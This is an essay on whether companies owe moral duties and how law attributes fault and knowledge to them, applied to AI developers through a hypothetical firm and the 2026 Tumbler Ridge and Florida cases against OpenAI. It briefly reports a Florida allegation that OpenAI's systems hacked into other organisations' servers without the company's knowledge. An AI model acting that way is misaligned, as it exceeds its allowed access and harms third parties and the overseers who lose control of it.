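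A company could owe duties even if its founder made every decision. According to Gendreau's (2020) review of *Group Duties*, Collins allows a group's decision procedure to exist entirely in its leader's head, provided that the leader thinks about what to do in that role rather than for private ends. The members must also be committed to the procedure and free to leave. Gendreau asks how much they need to know about it. If a member stays because she believes that the leader deliberates carefully, when in fact he rolls dice, it is unclear whether she is committed to the procedure he actually uses.

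### Twenty projects

Suppose Tarn has twenty teams, each with a project that adds an independent 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the coming year. Tarn forbids any project with a risk above 0.5%. Each team checks its own project, finds it well within the limit and goes ahead. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2%,

which is four times what Tarn would accept from a single project. No team has broken the rule, and no team could have fixed the problem by itself, because cancelling one project would only lower the total to about 1.9%.

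If Tarn applied the 0.5% limit to the total, five such projects would use it up, and no team could tell from its own files whether it was one of the five. Tarn could instead limit each team to 0.025%, which would keep the total for all twenty just under 0.5%. The teams could then work separately, but someone would first have to count them to set the limit. If Tarn started twenty more teams under the same rule, the total would rise to about 1%.

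The figure of 2% also depends on the projects being independent. If all twenty relied on one safeguard and would fail together or not at all, the chance of catastrophe would be only 0.1%. But projects can make one another more dangerous. One team's model might find weaknesses in software while another's can work online for days without supervision, and neither team's estimate covers a criminal who uses both. Only someone who knows about both projects can estimate that risk.

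The total risk from Tarn's projects matters even if each project is acceptable on its own. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised a similar puzzle against theories that use a threshold of moral certainty. Suppose we may act against X because X is very unlikely to be innocent, and against Y for the same reason. The chance that at least one of them is innocent may still be above the threshold. In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reply that rights protect people one at a time, so the combined chance wrongs nobody. That is a good answer when X and Y are different people, but Tarn's projects all endanger the same people. A farmer in Malawi faces almost twenty times as much risk from the twenty projects as from any one of them, so even a theory that considers only individuals must count the total.

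### Whether the chief executive owes the duty

Individualists can reply that Tarn employs people to oversee the whole company. Its chief executive can collect and add up the teams' figures and cancel fifteen projects, and the board can order him to do so. On this view, the example shows only that the team heads are the wrong people to owe the duty.

Much of this is right. If the chief executive sees the 2% and does nothing, he can't excuse himself by saying that the duty was Tarn's. Needing other people's help doesn't excuse him either, since a parent who relies on the school bus still has a duty to get her child to school. But his post only lets him press for a lower total. The board may overrule him, and the teams may give him false figures. If he does everything he can and the board overrules him, he has done what he owed, but the public still faces a 2% risk that someone ought to have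 reduced.

The individualist can assign the duty to the directors, but each of them has only one vote. If they owe it together, as a board that decides by a procedure, a group owes the duty after all, though a smaller one than Tarn. If each owes only a vote and an honest attempt to persuade the others, they may all do this and still fail because the teams misled them.

Suppose the chief executive resigns in March and his successor starts in June. The projects keep running, and the directors ought to put someone in charge of the total. Collins would say this is because Tarn still has a duty to keep the total down. An individualist can say that the danger to the public directly gives the directors a reason to do this, and can find a new individual duty for every such gap, so no example of this kind will refute that strategy. But a single duty that stays with Tarn is a simpler explanation than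 a series of duties that start and stop as people change jobs. This favours collectivism if companies are agents, though it does not help to prove that they are.

Collins makes a large concession to individualists by accepting that whenever a company breaches a duty, some member has also failed in a duty at some point. She adapts an example of Frank Jackson's in which everyone drives to work at 80, although everyone would be safer at 60. Each driver knows that the others will not slow down and that slowing down alone would cause dangerous overtaking. If the drivers all work for one delivery company, Collins blames its managers or founders for not building enough trust for the drivers to slow down together. If no manager or founder could have built that trust, she argues, the company could not have built it either, so it never had the duty.

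This inference seems too quick if "could not" covers what would be too much to ask of a person, as Collins allows. Working out how twenty AI products interact is too much to ask of any one manager, but not of a company that can hire fifty people to do it. Collins can reply that somebody should then have proposed hiring them, and usually somebody should. But suppose everyone reasonably, though wrongly, believed that the board would refuse. Collins says in one place that such a belief merely excuses a member who fails in a duty, and in another that it can stop the company's duty from arising. On the second view, Tarn would owe the public less because its staff had lost hope of persuading the board, so the first is more plausible.

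### The industry's total

The same arithmetic applies across companies. If four companies each kept their own total at 0.5%, the public would face a risk of about 2%, and nobody oversees all four. On Collins's view, the industry cannot owe a duty to reduce this risk because it has no decision procedure, but each company may have a *coordination duty*, which is a duty to respond to what the others do with the aim of reducing the total risk. Sometimes this means helping to set up a body that can decide for all of them. If Collins is right, OpenAI was at least partly fulfilling a duty to the public when it called for limits agreed between companies, and a company that refused even to discuss such limits would need a good reason.

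### Counting, listening and stopping

Collins imagines that the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières had a duty to work in Syria during the war but no procedures for doing so. None of its members could then have used their posts to work there. She says the charity's duty would become a duty to create the posts it needed. By the same reasoning, a company that must keep the danger to the public within a limit must also make itself able to do so.

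Tarn must first keep count of the total, which requires a record of every project and every model still in use, estimates that its staff can compare, and someone who looks for dangerous combinations. Appointing a risk officer is not enough if teams can refuse to show her their results. Porter, Ryan and colleagues propose in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) that the responsibilities of a role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. For example, an engineer should not have to meet a deadline that conflicts with making the product safe. Tying a risk officer's bonus to the launch date creates the same kind of conflict.

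The count depends on the information behind it, so warnings must reach the people who decide. If a warning has to go through four managers and each passes on 80% of what they hear, only 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of warnings arrive. A second, independent route that works equally well would raise this to about 65%. Collins describes another way for a warning to get lost. Sam, an executive, does nothing about a problem because she reasonably believes that her very competent colleague Ellie will deal with it alone. If Ellie thinks the same about Sam, the board hears nothing. Tarn can prevent this by naming one person who must report the problem and another who must check that the report arrived.

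Finally, the company must remain able to stop. Once Tarn publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can keep a copy and Tarn cannot withdraw the model by a later vote. Tarn might also sign a contract that forbids it to switch a model off, or borrow so much that it could not survive a month without sales. Collins looks back to the decision that caused the inability, so a company cannot escape its duty to stop by making stopping impossible. If Tarn gave up its power to withdraw the model without good reason, it breached its duty at that point, even if it cannot withdraw the model today.

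None of these duties forbids a particular product. A company can breach them even when nothing goes wrong, as the *Herald*'s owners did on every safe crossing.

### Duties without personhood

The United Nations' 2011 *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* state that companies should "avoid infringing on the human rights of others" and address harm in which they are involved. This responsibility applies wherever they operate, whether or not the local government meets its own obligations. The principles are voluntary in that no court enforces them, but a moral duty can bind without legal enforcement, as a promise to a friend does.

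Werhane (2015), in *Corporate Moral Agency and the Responsibility to Respect Human Rights*, argues that companies can have such responsibilities without being moral persons. She calls a company a *secondary moral agent*. It acts only through people and takes moral considerations into account only if people bring them in, but it can still be responsible for the result. She rejects French's early view that companies are persons, because companies cannot act independently of people. She also rejects the view that a company is merely a collection of individuals, because we cannot always divide its actions among those individuals.

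Werhane uses the BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico to show how hard it can be to trace fault to individuals. Hyundai had built the rig, Transocean owned and operated it, and BP leased it. Thousands of people contributed to its construction and safety, and nobody could identify everyone at fault. This is a good reason for the law to treat BP as a single defendant, but it does not show that BP itself was at fault, since individuals may be guilty even if we can't find them. The twenty projects support her view better, because there the total is too high even though we know exactly what every team did.

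Her account makes the duty to listen especially important. If a company can respond to moral reasons only when its people supply them, it can no longer do so once it silences those people.

Porter and colleagues are closer to individualism. They accept that institutions can have moral duties but treat an institution's moral agency as ultimately reducible to that of its members. This simplification is reasonable for their aim of tracing who contributed to an accident. It would help Tarn's twenty teams less, because it leaves open which members' duties add up to a duty to limit the total.

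### Duty without blame, and blame without duty

Collins warns in *The Tripartite Model* against assuming that a company owes a duty exactly when it would deserve blame for failing to carry it out, because a duty is something to reason from when deciding what to do, while blame is a response to what someone has done. Sepinwall's argument from guilt, for example, rules out only blame, so it is no objection to Tarn's duties to count its risks, listen to warnings and remain able to stop.

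Jackson's original drivers are ordinary commuters, and Jackson thinks the group is to blame for driving at 80 although no individual driver is. On Collins's view, the commuters cannot owe a duty as a group because they have no way of deciding anything together. Piovarchy's logging company, which cannot put the environment before profit, is a harder case. One might say that it cannot owe the villagers a duty, although they can rightly blame it for poisoning their water.

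But the villagers' complaint is surely that the company did something it owed them not to do. It may well have owed them this even on Collins's account. According to Gendreau, that account requires only that at least one member be able to use their role to attend to moral considerations. It is therefore easier to accept that a company can have a duty without being open to blame than that it can be blamed without having had a duty.

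### Whether duties bring rights

Some people resist assigning moral duties to companies because they fear that companies would gain rights in return. Werhane thinks the fear has some basis. In her view, anyone who claims a right must respect the same right in others, and anyone who must respect a right can also claim it. If companies must respect human rights, they therefore have moral rights of their own. But she holds that a company's rights derive from those of individuals, must not exceed them, and cover economic activity but not politics. She therefore objects to the *Citizens United* ruling, since few voters can match a company's wealth.

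Werhane also worries that very broad duties would give companies too much power. After the Nigerian government killed the activist Ken Saro-Wiwa and eight other dissidents from a region where Shell produced oil, critics faulted Shell for not intervening. Werhane replies that intervention would have looked like neo-colonialism. A duty not to endanger the public raises this problem less often, because a company can fulfil it mainly by controlling its own conduct. A duty to protect the public from rivals' models would be more worrying, since Tarn might claim to need power over those rivals.

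List denies that duties and rights have to come together. He distinguishes rights an agent has because the agent matters in itself from *derivative* rights, which exist because they serve something else. Doctors have special rights in their work because those rights serve society. Companies can likewise have rights to own property, hire staff and make contracts, as long as those rights serve people.

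List argues that a being matters in itself only if it has at least the potential for conscious experience, which companies almost certainly lack. He finds other tests worse. Requiring membership of the human species would exclude all other animals. Requiring the ability to pursue goals would include BP and self-driving cars, while requiring the ability to make moral judgments would include some companies and exclude the great apes. On List's view, an ape can have rights even though it has no duties, and a company can have duties even if its only rights are those that serve others.

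Eric Orts and Sepinwall, whom Werhane quotes, divide corporate rights by their source. A company inherits a *secondary* right from individuals, as a family firm might inherit religious freedom from its owners. A *primary* right belongs to the company directly, like the right of political speech in *Citizens United*. On this approach, a company that claims a secondary right has to say whose right it inherited, and it cannot do so by showing that it owes duties.

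The difference matters most when a company can keep the public safe only by closing. A person whose existence endangered others would have a right to life, to be weighed against the others' safety. If List is correct, Tarn has no such right, although its employees could still ask for their wages and its customers for fair notice.

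## How the law attributes fault and knowledge to a company

If a company owes the public a duty, a court needs some way to tell when the company has broken it. Companies act through people and machines, so the evidence in court is mostly about what particular employees did and knew. An *attribution rule* is a legal rule that determines whose acts, intentions or knowledge count as the company's. For example, a rule might count a manager's knowledge of a danger as the company's knowledge.

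Countries have very different rules for attributing guilt to a company, and the rule can decide a case. The *Herald*'s owners escaped conviction because English law then attributed to a company only the guilt of its most senior people. If the assistant bosun had been guilty of a crime, an American court could have attributed his guilt to the company.

### A crime by any employee

American federal courts use the widest rule. A company is guilty of a crime if an employee committed it in the course of the job and meant, at least in part, to benefit the company.

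The Supreme Court approved the idea in 1909, in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States*. Two of the railroad's traffic managers had secretly refunded part of the published freight rate to sugar shippers. Congress had banned such rebates and provided that an employee's act in the course of the job counted as the railroad's. The railroad objected that a fine would punish innocent shareholders. Velasquez later made much the same complaint about blaming companies. The Court answered that companies handled nearly all interstate commerce, so the government could not control rebates if companies were immune.

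Because this rule attributes an employee's offence to the company, a company can be guilty of a crime it tried to prevent. In 1972 a federal appeal court upheld the conviction of Hilton Hotels for joining a boycott of certain suppliers, although managers had told the employee not to take part. But at least one employee must have committed the whole offence, so if one knew a product was dangerous and another sold it, there may be no offence to attribute to the company.

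Employers have long had to pay for damage their employees do at work. This rule does not depend on any theory of corporate agency, and nobody infers from it that the employer shared the employee's intentions. An individualist can support it as a way to make owners supervise their staff.

### The directing mind

English courts took the opposite approach. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a supermarket had advertised washing powder at a reduced price. When the reduced packets ran out, an assistant put out full-price ones, the manager did not notice, and a customer was charged the full price. Tesco had a defence if it had taken proper care itself and "another person" was at fault. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the shop's manager counted as "another person". Only the directors, and anyone to whom they had given full control of part of the business, were Tesco's *directing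 mind*. Lord Reid said that such a person acts "as the company" and not merely for it.

This works well for tiny companies. The first English company convicted of manslaughter, in 1994, was a small firm that ran an activity centre, where four teenagers had drowned on a canoe trip. Its managing director was so closely involved in running the centre that his guilt was plainly the firm's. In a large company, many people share the decisions and few have full control. *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026* (Benson, Good and colleagues, 2026) attributes the collapse of several prominent prosecutions to this. In 2018 the High Court refused to revive fraud charges against Barclays, partly because the bank's board had not given its chief executive and finance director full control over the deal. A company could therefore make itself harder to convict by dividing authority among more people.

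In theory, this rule treats the mind of a person at the top of the company as the company's own. This suits a company whose founder decides everything. But it leaves no room for List and Pettit's claim that a company can reach a view that none of its members holds, and it derives the company's guilt from that person's.

### A rule chosen for the statute's purpose

In *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia v Securities Commission* (1995), an appeal from New Zealand, the Privy Council loosened the English rule. Meridian's chief investment officer had used the company's money to buy a large stake in another firm. The law required anyone who knew they held such a stake to disclose it at once. Meridian's directors didn't know about the purchase, so under the directing-mind test the company could say that it hadn't known either.

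Lord Hoffmann held that a court should first ask what the statute is for, and then whose knowledge must count as the company's for the statute to work. This statute was meant to ensure that the market quickly learned who was buying shares. If only the directors' knowledge counted, companies could avoid disclosure by letting their directors remain ignorant. The investment officer had authority to buy the shares, so his knowledge counted as Meridian's.

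The approach is sensible, but it makes the law hard to predict. Two judges can disagree about a statute's purpose, and a company may not learn whose knowledge counts until it loses its case. The approach also doesn't help if no single employee knew enough. Hoffmann based it on the theory that there is "no such thing as the company as such", only the rules that apply. That is close to Moen's view that corporate agents are a useful fiction. French could also accept the result, since Meridian's own rules had authorised the officer to buy.

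### Any senior manager

Britain has now replaced most of the directing-mind test in criminal law. Under section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, when a senior manager commits an offence while acting within the "actual or apparent" scope of their authority, the organisation commits it too. A senior manager is anyone, whatever their job title, who plays a significant role in running the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in deciding how they are run. A 2023 statute had introduced the same rule for fraud and other economic crimes, and section 250 extended it to all offences from 29 June 2026. A briefing by the law firm CMS, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), lists computer misuse, pollution and assault among the crimes for which a company could now be liable.

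The rule has odd results. Excellent safeguards are no defence, and, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026), a company can even be guilty of a fraud of which it was the victim, if its finance director used the powers of the post to steal from it. French would call that theft the director's act, not the company's. He would also say that Tarn did not release its model when its chief executive secretly telephoned an engineer to order the launch. If the release was a crime, however, Tarn would probably be guilty under section 250, because ordering a launch is the kind of thing chief executives do.

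Somebody senior must still have committed the whole offence. In the *Herald* case, a wider definition of "senior" would have helped the prosecution only if one of the extra people it covered was guilty. Nobody had brought a prosecution under the 2023 version by July 2026, so the meanings of "substantial part" and "apparent authority" are still unsettled. The 2023 version also excludes conduct wholly abroad, unless the company would have committed the offence if the conduct had been its own.

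### Bad management and bad culture

The ferry disaster did lead to a law, the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, under which an organisation can be guilty even if no individual is. An organisation commits the offence if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care owed to the victim. A breach is gross if the conduct falls far below what one could reasonably expect of the organisation. The jury may consider whether attitudes or accepted practices in the organisation encouraged the failure. If the Act had been in force in 1987, prosecutors could have argued that the company committed the offence by running a ferry line with nobody in charge of safety.

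The Act keeps some of the older thinking, because the way senior management ran the company's activities must be a substantial element in the breach. This is easier to show where the boss is on site every day. The first company convicted, in 2011, was a small firm with one director. One of the firm's employees had died when a trial pit collapsed on him. A large company might leave safety to middle managers and then argue that its senior managers had little to do with the breach. The prosecution can reply that leaving safety to people without enough authority was a decision by senior management.

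Australia's federal Criminal Code applies a similar idea to crimes that require intention, knowledge or recklessness. An employee must have done the forbidden act, but the prosecution can use the company's *corporate culture* to show that it authorised or permitted the crime. The Code defines this as an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice in the company or in the relevant part of it. The prosecution can prove either that the culture "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" the offence, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey the law.

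Both statutes fit French's theory better than any rule based on one person's guilt does. Under the Code, a court can consider what a company's managers reward, not only what its handbook says. But culture is hard to prove, because the concept is vague and any large company can produce training slides that condemn crime. Australian prosecutors have rarely relied on the Code's culture provisions.

### Adding up what employees know

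In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeal court let a jury combine what several employees knew, whereas the rules described so far trace each item of a company's knowledge to one person or to its culture. Banks had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000. The bank did not report 31 such withdrawals by one customer, who each time used several cheques that were individually below that amount. It argued that no employee had both known about the withdrawals and understood that the law required a report. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew them all. The appeal court approved this instruction, reasoning that companies divide up knowledge as they divide up work and should not gain a defence by doing so.

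Other courts have resisted combining what different people in a company did or knew. When relatives of those who died on the *Herald* asked an English court to consider adding together the failings of several people, Lord Justice Bingham replied that one person's guilt could not strengthen the case against another, and that the same applied to a company. In 2010 an American appeal court threw out a verdict against Science Applications International Corporation, a contractor accused of hiding conflicts of interest from the nuclear regulator. The jury had been told it could pool employees' knowledge, and the court objected that this would let someone prove a guilty state of mind by combining pieces of innocent knowledge from people who had never spoken to one another.

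The objection to pooling employees' knowledge is strongest where the law requires intention or dishonesty. If one employee tells a customer that a house is dry and another knows that it is damp, the company has made a false statement, but nobody has lied. Pooling is more plausible where the law requires only knowledge of facts. *Bank of New England* is also less radical than it sounds, because the court relied in part on evidence that the bank had been indifferent to its reporting duties.

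Theories of corporate agency give surprisingly little support to pooling facts held in different parts of a company. On List and Pettit's account, a group believes what its procedure leads it to accept and act on, and facts held in three separate files have not been through that procedure. They are better evidence of what the company could have known than of what it knew, though that is enough for List's information condition. A company that could easily have put the facts together may be negligent, which is a serious fault but different from knowing about a danger and ignoring it.

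### Intention in a system

Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, has proposed a way to identify a company's intentions without examining any individual's state of mind. Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, calls it *systems intentionality*. On this view, the systems of conduct a company uses both embody and reveal its intentions.

Bant's example is a cook following a recipe. If someone creams butter and sugar, adds eggs and flour and puts the mixture in the oven, we can tell they mean to bake a cake. It makes no difference if a machine beats the eggs, or if a helper folds in the flour while hoping the cake will fail. Suppose the cook claims to be following a cake recipe but produces pancakes. This could be a mistake, perhaps caused by a broken food processor. But if pancakes appear every day and the cook changes nothing, the cook means to make pancakes.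 Bant would also presume that a company knows the critical features of its own systems, since a system could hardly keep working by accident, and would require the company to prove any mistake.

Two judges adopted this reasoning in the High Court of Australia's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). Captain Cook College sold online courses costing up to $20,000. The government paid the fees, and students still enrolled on a set date owed it the money plus a 20% charge. The college found most of its students through sales agents who earned commission once that date had passed. It knew that some agents misled people and signed up some who could barely read or had no computer.

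The college had two safeguards. Its staff phoned each applicant about two days after the application, when the agent would be absent, and they withdrew unreachable students before the debt fell due. About half of all students were leaving before then. The college also had an audit showing that 85% of the students who went into debt at a partner's campus, which made no such withdrawals, had never logged in. In September 2015, with enrolments falling and agents complaining, the college stopped the withdrawals and had the call made with the agent present. Monthly revenue rose from $326,125 in August to $18.9 million in December. Of roughly 6,000 students who enrolled in that period and went into debt, 86.5% never logged in.

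The college said it had never intended agents to mislead anyone. All seven judges dismissed its appeal. Justice Gordon wrote that corporations "think" and act through systems, and inferred the college's intention from the way it had dismantled its safeguards. Justice Edelman held that it was enough that the college's system used misconduct or unsuitable enrolments as a means to profit, and that the regulator did not have to show that any individual had chosen them for that purpose.

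Bant and Edelman differ about which systems belong to a company. Edelman wrote of systems built with the authority of senior people. Bant worries that this would bring back the directing mind, because executives could let a bad practice continue and say they had never approved it. She would count any practice that the company trains people in, rewards or fails to correct. Her view seems better, for the same reason that French's defenders identify a company's policy by what it regularly funds and approves. Bant says much will depend on how later courts treat the case.

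The approach fits French's later view of intention as planning, and it is useful for companies that have automated many of their decisions, but it has limits when applied to endangerment. Captain Cook College needed unsuitable students to stay enrolled because its revenue came from them, but an AI company that drops a safety test to launch sooner earns nothing from the disaster that may follow. Its system is evidence that it intends to launch early and perhaps that it accepts the danger. Recklessness is a more accurate charge than intent, because the company doesn't aim at the danger.

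### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five pupils and a member of staff at a school, and then herself. About two dozen others were injured. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account for content about gun violence, and the company had closed it. OpenAI has said it considered telling the police but did not, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026). She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting. In April Sam Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

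The parties dispute what happened inside OpenAI. Seven suits filed that month allege that a safety team urged management to notify the authorities and that the company's leaders chose only to close the account (NPR, *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT*, 2026). Thirty more suits, filed on 2 September, make a new allegation that the global affairs team under Chris Lehane, which handles public relations, overruled the safety staff, and that Altman ratified the decision (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). Lehane is not a defendant. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved, denied that public relations played any part, and said that the investigators report to Kwon himself.

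Later in September, the province of British Columbia also sued, alleging negligence and an unsafe product (TechSpot, *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). By then OpenAI had filed dozens of motions asking the American court to dismiss the victims' suits (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). Its lawyers argue that any case belongs in British Columbia (Proctor, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

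These are civil suits, and most of the rules above come from the criminal law of other countries. To compare the rules, we can use a hypothetical law that makes it a crime to know that a user is a credible threat to other people's lives and not tell the police. The table applies each rule to three versions of events. In the first, which is close to what the plaintiffs allege, the leaders knew the threat was credible and kept quiet. In the second, one reviewer knew, but a middle manager honestly disagreed and closed the account. In the third, several reviewers each read a few messages that seemed harmless and were alarming only when read together. The second and third versions are invented.

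| Rule | Leaders knew | One reviewer knew | Nobody saw the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any employee | Guilty | Probably guilty | Not guilty |
| Directing mind | Guilty if those leaders had full control | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Purpose of the statute | Guilty | Probably guilty | Not guilty |
| Senior manager | Guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Corporate culture | Guilty | Guilty if the culture tolerated silence | Doubtful |
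| Pooled knowledge | Guilty | Guilty | Possibly guilty |
| Systems | Guilty | Depends on the usual practice | Depends on the usual practice |

The choice of rule hardly matters if the leaders knew, but it matters a great deal in the second version, where the company's guilt may rest on the knowledge of the one person who wanted to call the police. That does not seem unfair to anyone, since the reviewer is not on trial, but it is an odd account of the company's state of mind. On List and Pettit's theory, the company believed the conclusion of its procedure, which was that the threat was not credible. The reviewer's warning shows that this belief was badly founded.

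In the third version, even pooling may fail to show that the company knew of a threat. Combining the messages gives the company all the evidence, but someone still has to conclude from it that there is a threat, and no one did.

On Bant's approach, a court would look beyond this one user and ask how often OpenAI's staff had recommended calling the police, what usually happened next, and whether a banned user could sign up again. A single returning user might be a mistake, but if banned users regularly came back and OpenAI knew and changed nothing, their return would begin to look like part of the design.

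The 2007 Act would raise a different question, because liability under it does not depend on knowledge. This too is only a comparison, since the Act covers only fatal harm suffered in the United Kingdom or closely connected with it. The Act would apply only if OpenAI owed the victims a duty of care. A jury would then consider how senior managers had organised the reporting of threats. OpenAI said in April that it notifies the police of an "imminent and credible" risk of harm. If it applied the same standard in June 2025, honest staff could have followed it without reporting an attack that was still eight months away. The fault, if there was one, would then be in the standard. But under a looser standard OpenAI would send the police many more private conversations, most of them harmless, and the jury would have to decide whether its choice of standard fell far below what could reasonably be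 expected.

### Florida's actions against OpenAI

A criminal investigation in Florida is testing several of these ideas. In April 2026 the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened it to determine whether OpenAI bears responsibility for a shooting at Florida State University a year earlier. The accused gunman had allegedly consulted ChatGPT. Under Florida law, someone who aids or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. Uthmeier said in his office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder".

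ChatGPT, though, is neither a person nor an employee, so rules that start from an employee's guilt cannot pass any "guilt" from ChatGPT to OpenAI. Prosecutors need to find fault in the people who built and ran it, or in the way the company organised them. Their subpoena suits that task, since it demanded organisational charts for three dates, a list of everyone working on ChatGPT with their roles, and every policy and training document since March 2024 on users' threats and on reporting crimes to the police. Together these are roughly French's decision structure in written form. In September Uthmeier also proposed a new law with criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). The proposal suggests that he sees a gap in the present law. The criminal investigation was still running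 in early September.

Florida also sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June, alleging that they had marketed ChatGPT as safe and failed to warn users of its dangers. On 28 September, Uthmeier asked a state court in Highlands County, in that suit, to bar OpenAI from developing AI models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Uthmeier's grounds included incidents in which OpenAI's systems had hacked into other organisations' servers, sometimes without the company's knowledge, according to *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026).

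That last point would help OpenAI in a criminal trial, because a company can hardly have intended what it did not know its models were doing. But it helps Florida's request for an order about future conduct, because a court can restrain a dangerous activity without finding anyone at fault, and a company that cannot tell what its products are doing is a good candidate for restraint.

Victims of the university shooting have brought their own suits. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, OpenAI asked a federal court in October to dismiss three of them, arguing that it is not liable for a criminal's use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product. The second argument matters because in many American states the seller of a defective product must pay for the harm it causes even if the seller was careful.

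### Liability without fault

Under *strict liability*, a company pays for harm that its activity caused, whether or not it was careless. Courts have long applied this rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite. Because liability depends on causation, a court does not have to decide what the company knew or whether it has a mind. In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, a Future of Life Institute paper published in July, Tsalidis (2026) proposes the same rule for those who develop and release the most powerful AI systems, if those systems cause catastrophic harm. Eight deaths, terrible as they were, would probably not count as catastrophic, because the paper is about failures too large for any victim or insurer to absorb.

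The proposal has an advantage over negligence. To find a company negligent, a court must decide which precautions were worth their cost, and the company usually knows far more about this than the court does. A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to assess its precautions honestly. If Tarn had to pay for an entire $1 trillion loss, it would buy the $50 million safeguard that halves the 0.1% chance of that loss.

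But no company can pay more than it has. If Tarn is worth $80 billion, the most it can lose is $80 billion, and the safeguard saves it only

0.0005 × $80 billion = $40 million,

which is less than the safeguard costs. The incentive is therefore weakest for the worst disasters, which are the ones the proposal is about. Governments could require companies to carry insurance, and an insurer would then have its own reason to demand safeguards. This helps with losses that insurers can bear. For the rest, a rule about who pays afterwards cannot replace rules about what a company may do beforehand.

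Even under strict liability, plaintiffs would still have to prove causation. In both shootings a person chose to kill, so OpenAI could dispute that its product caused the deaths.

### Why a verdict does not settle moral fault

Lawmakers choose attribution rules partly for reasons unrelated to what a company deserves. In *New York Central* the Court wanted to stop rebates, and in *Meridian* the judges wanted the market to be informed. Strict liability is meant to compensate victims and encourage care. The law can also hold a company liable for what an earlier company did, and courts in shipping cases sometimes proceed against the ship itself, though nobody considers the ship blameworthy. Even if the reasons for a rule are good, a conviction under it is not evidence that the company could understand what it did or choose otherwise.

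The rules can also produce different verdicts. In the second version of Tumbler Ridge, the company is probably guilty under the American rule and innocent under section 250. Its moral fault cannot depend on which country holds the trial, so at least one verdict must be wrong about whether the company is morally at fault.

The law also requires less for knowledge than morality does. Blake Wills, a senior manager at Captain Cook College's parent company, argued that he could not have been party to unconscionable conduct unless he knew that it was wrong. The High Court of Australia held that he only had to know the facts that made it wrong. That is a reasonable rule for imposing a penalty, because otherwise the least scrupulous managers would be the least likely to be penalised. Moral blame may require more, and no attribution rule was designed to settle whether an agent that knows the facts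 but misses their moral significance has an excuse.

Some legal findings are still good evidence about moral fault. A finding that a company's managers removed a safeguard because it was reducing sales, even though they knew it worked, is strong evidence about the company, and would be even if no court could punish anyone for it. A finding that the company is guilty because one employee broke the rules is weak evidence.

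## When a company deserves blame, and which excuses hold

A company that can tell right from wrong and act on that judgment can deserve blame (unless Sepinwall is right that blame requires a capacity for guilt). If it exposes the public to serious danger without an excuse, it deserves blame, and how much depends partly on what it intended and knew.

### Intention, recklessness, negligence and mistake

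A company *intends* harm if the harm is part of its plan. Tarn would intend harm if it trained a model to break into a rival's computers and wreck them. A company is *reckless* if it knows of a serious and unjustified risk and goes ahead anyway. Tarn was reckless when its committee read that its model helped amateurs make a virus and voted to release it because a rival was about to launch. A company is *negligent* if it doesn't know of the danger but should have found out. Tarn would be negligent if it let a model work online for days without anyone checking what it did. A company makes an *innocent mistake* if it took all the care the stakes required and still missed the danger, for instance because several independent laboratories tested the model by the best available methods and none could have found the fault.

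Whether a person was reckless or merely negligent depends on what that person was aware of. This test is harder to apply to a company, because the employee who knows about a risk may not be the one who decides whether to take it. If a tester knew that the safeguards failed but her report never reached the committee, on List and Pettit's theory Tarn did not believe that they failed. Tarn was therefore negligent in losing the report, but not reckless about the virus.

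A company is still to blame if it loses reports on purpose. If Tarn's executives tell the testers to put nothing alarming in writing, Tarn has adopted a policy of running risks without learning how large they are. That is reckless, even if nobody on the committee ever hears about the virus.

Intending a harm is usually worse than risking the same harm, but the size of the harm matters too. For example, a company that risks a million lives is more blameworthy than one that plans to wreck a rival's computers.

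### Blame when no harm follows

Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models after equally careless tests. A terrorist kills forty people with help from one model, while by luck nobody misuses the other. Both companies made the same choice on the same evidence, and neither controlled the terrorist. If blame depends only on what an agent controls, they deserve equal blame, though most people would blame the company whose model was misused far more.

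Some philosophers think luck can make an agent more blameworthy, so they would blame the first company more because it killed people and the second did not. But the deaths may affect only what the companies owe. The first owes forty families an apology and compensation, which explains much of the difference in our reactions without implying that it made a worse choice.

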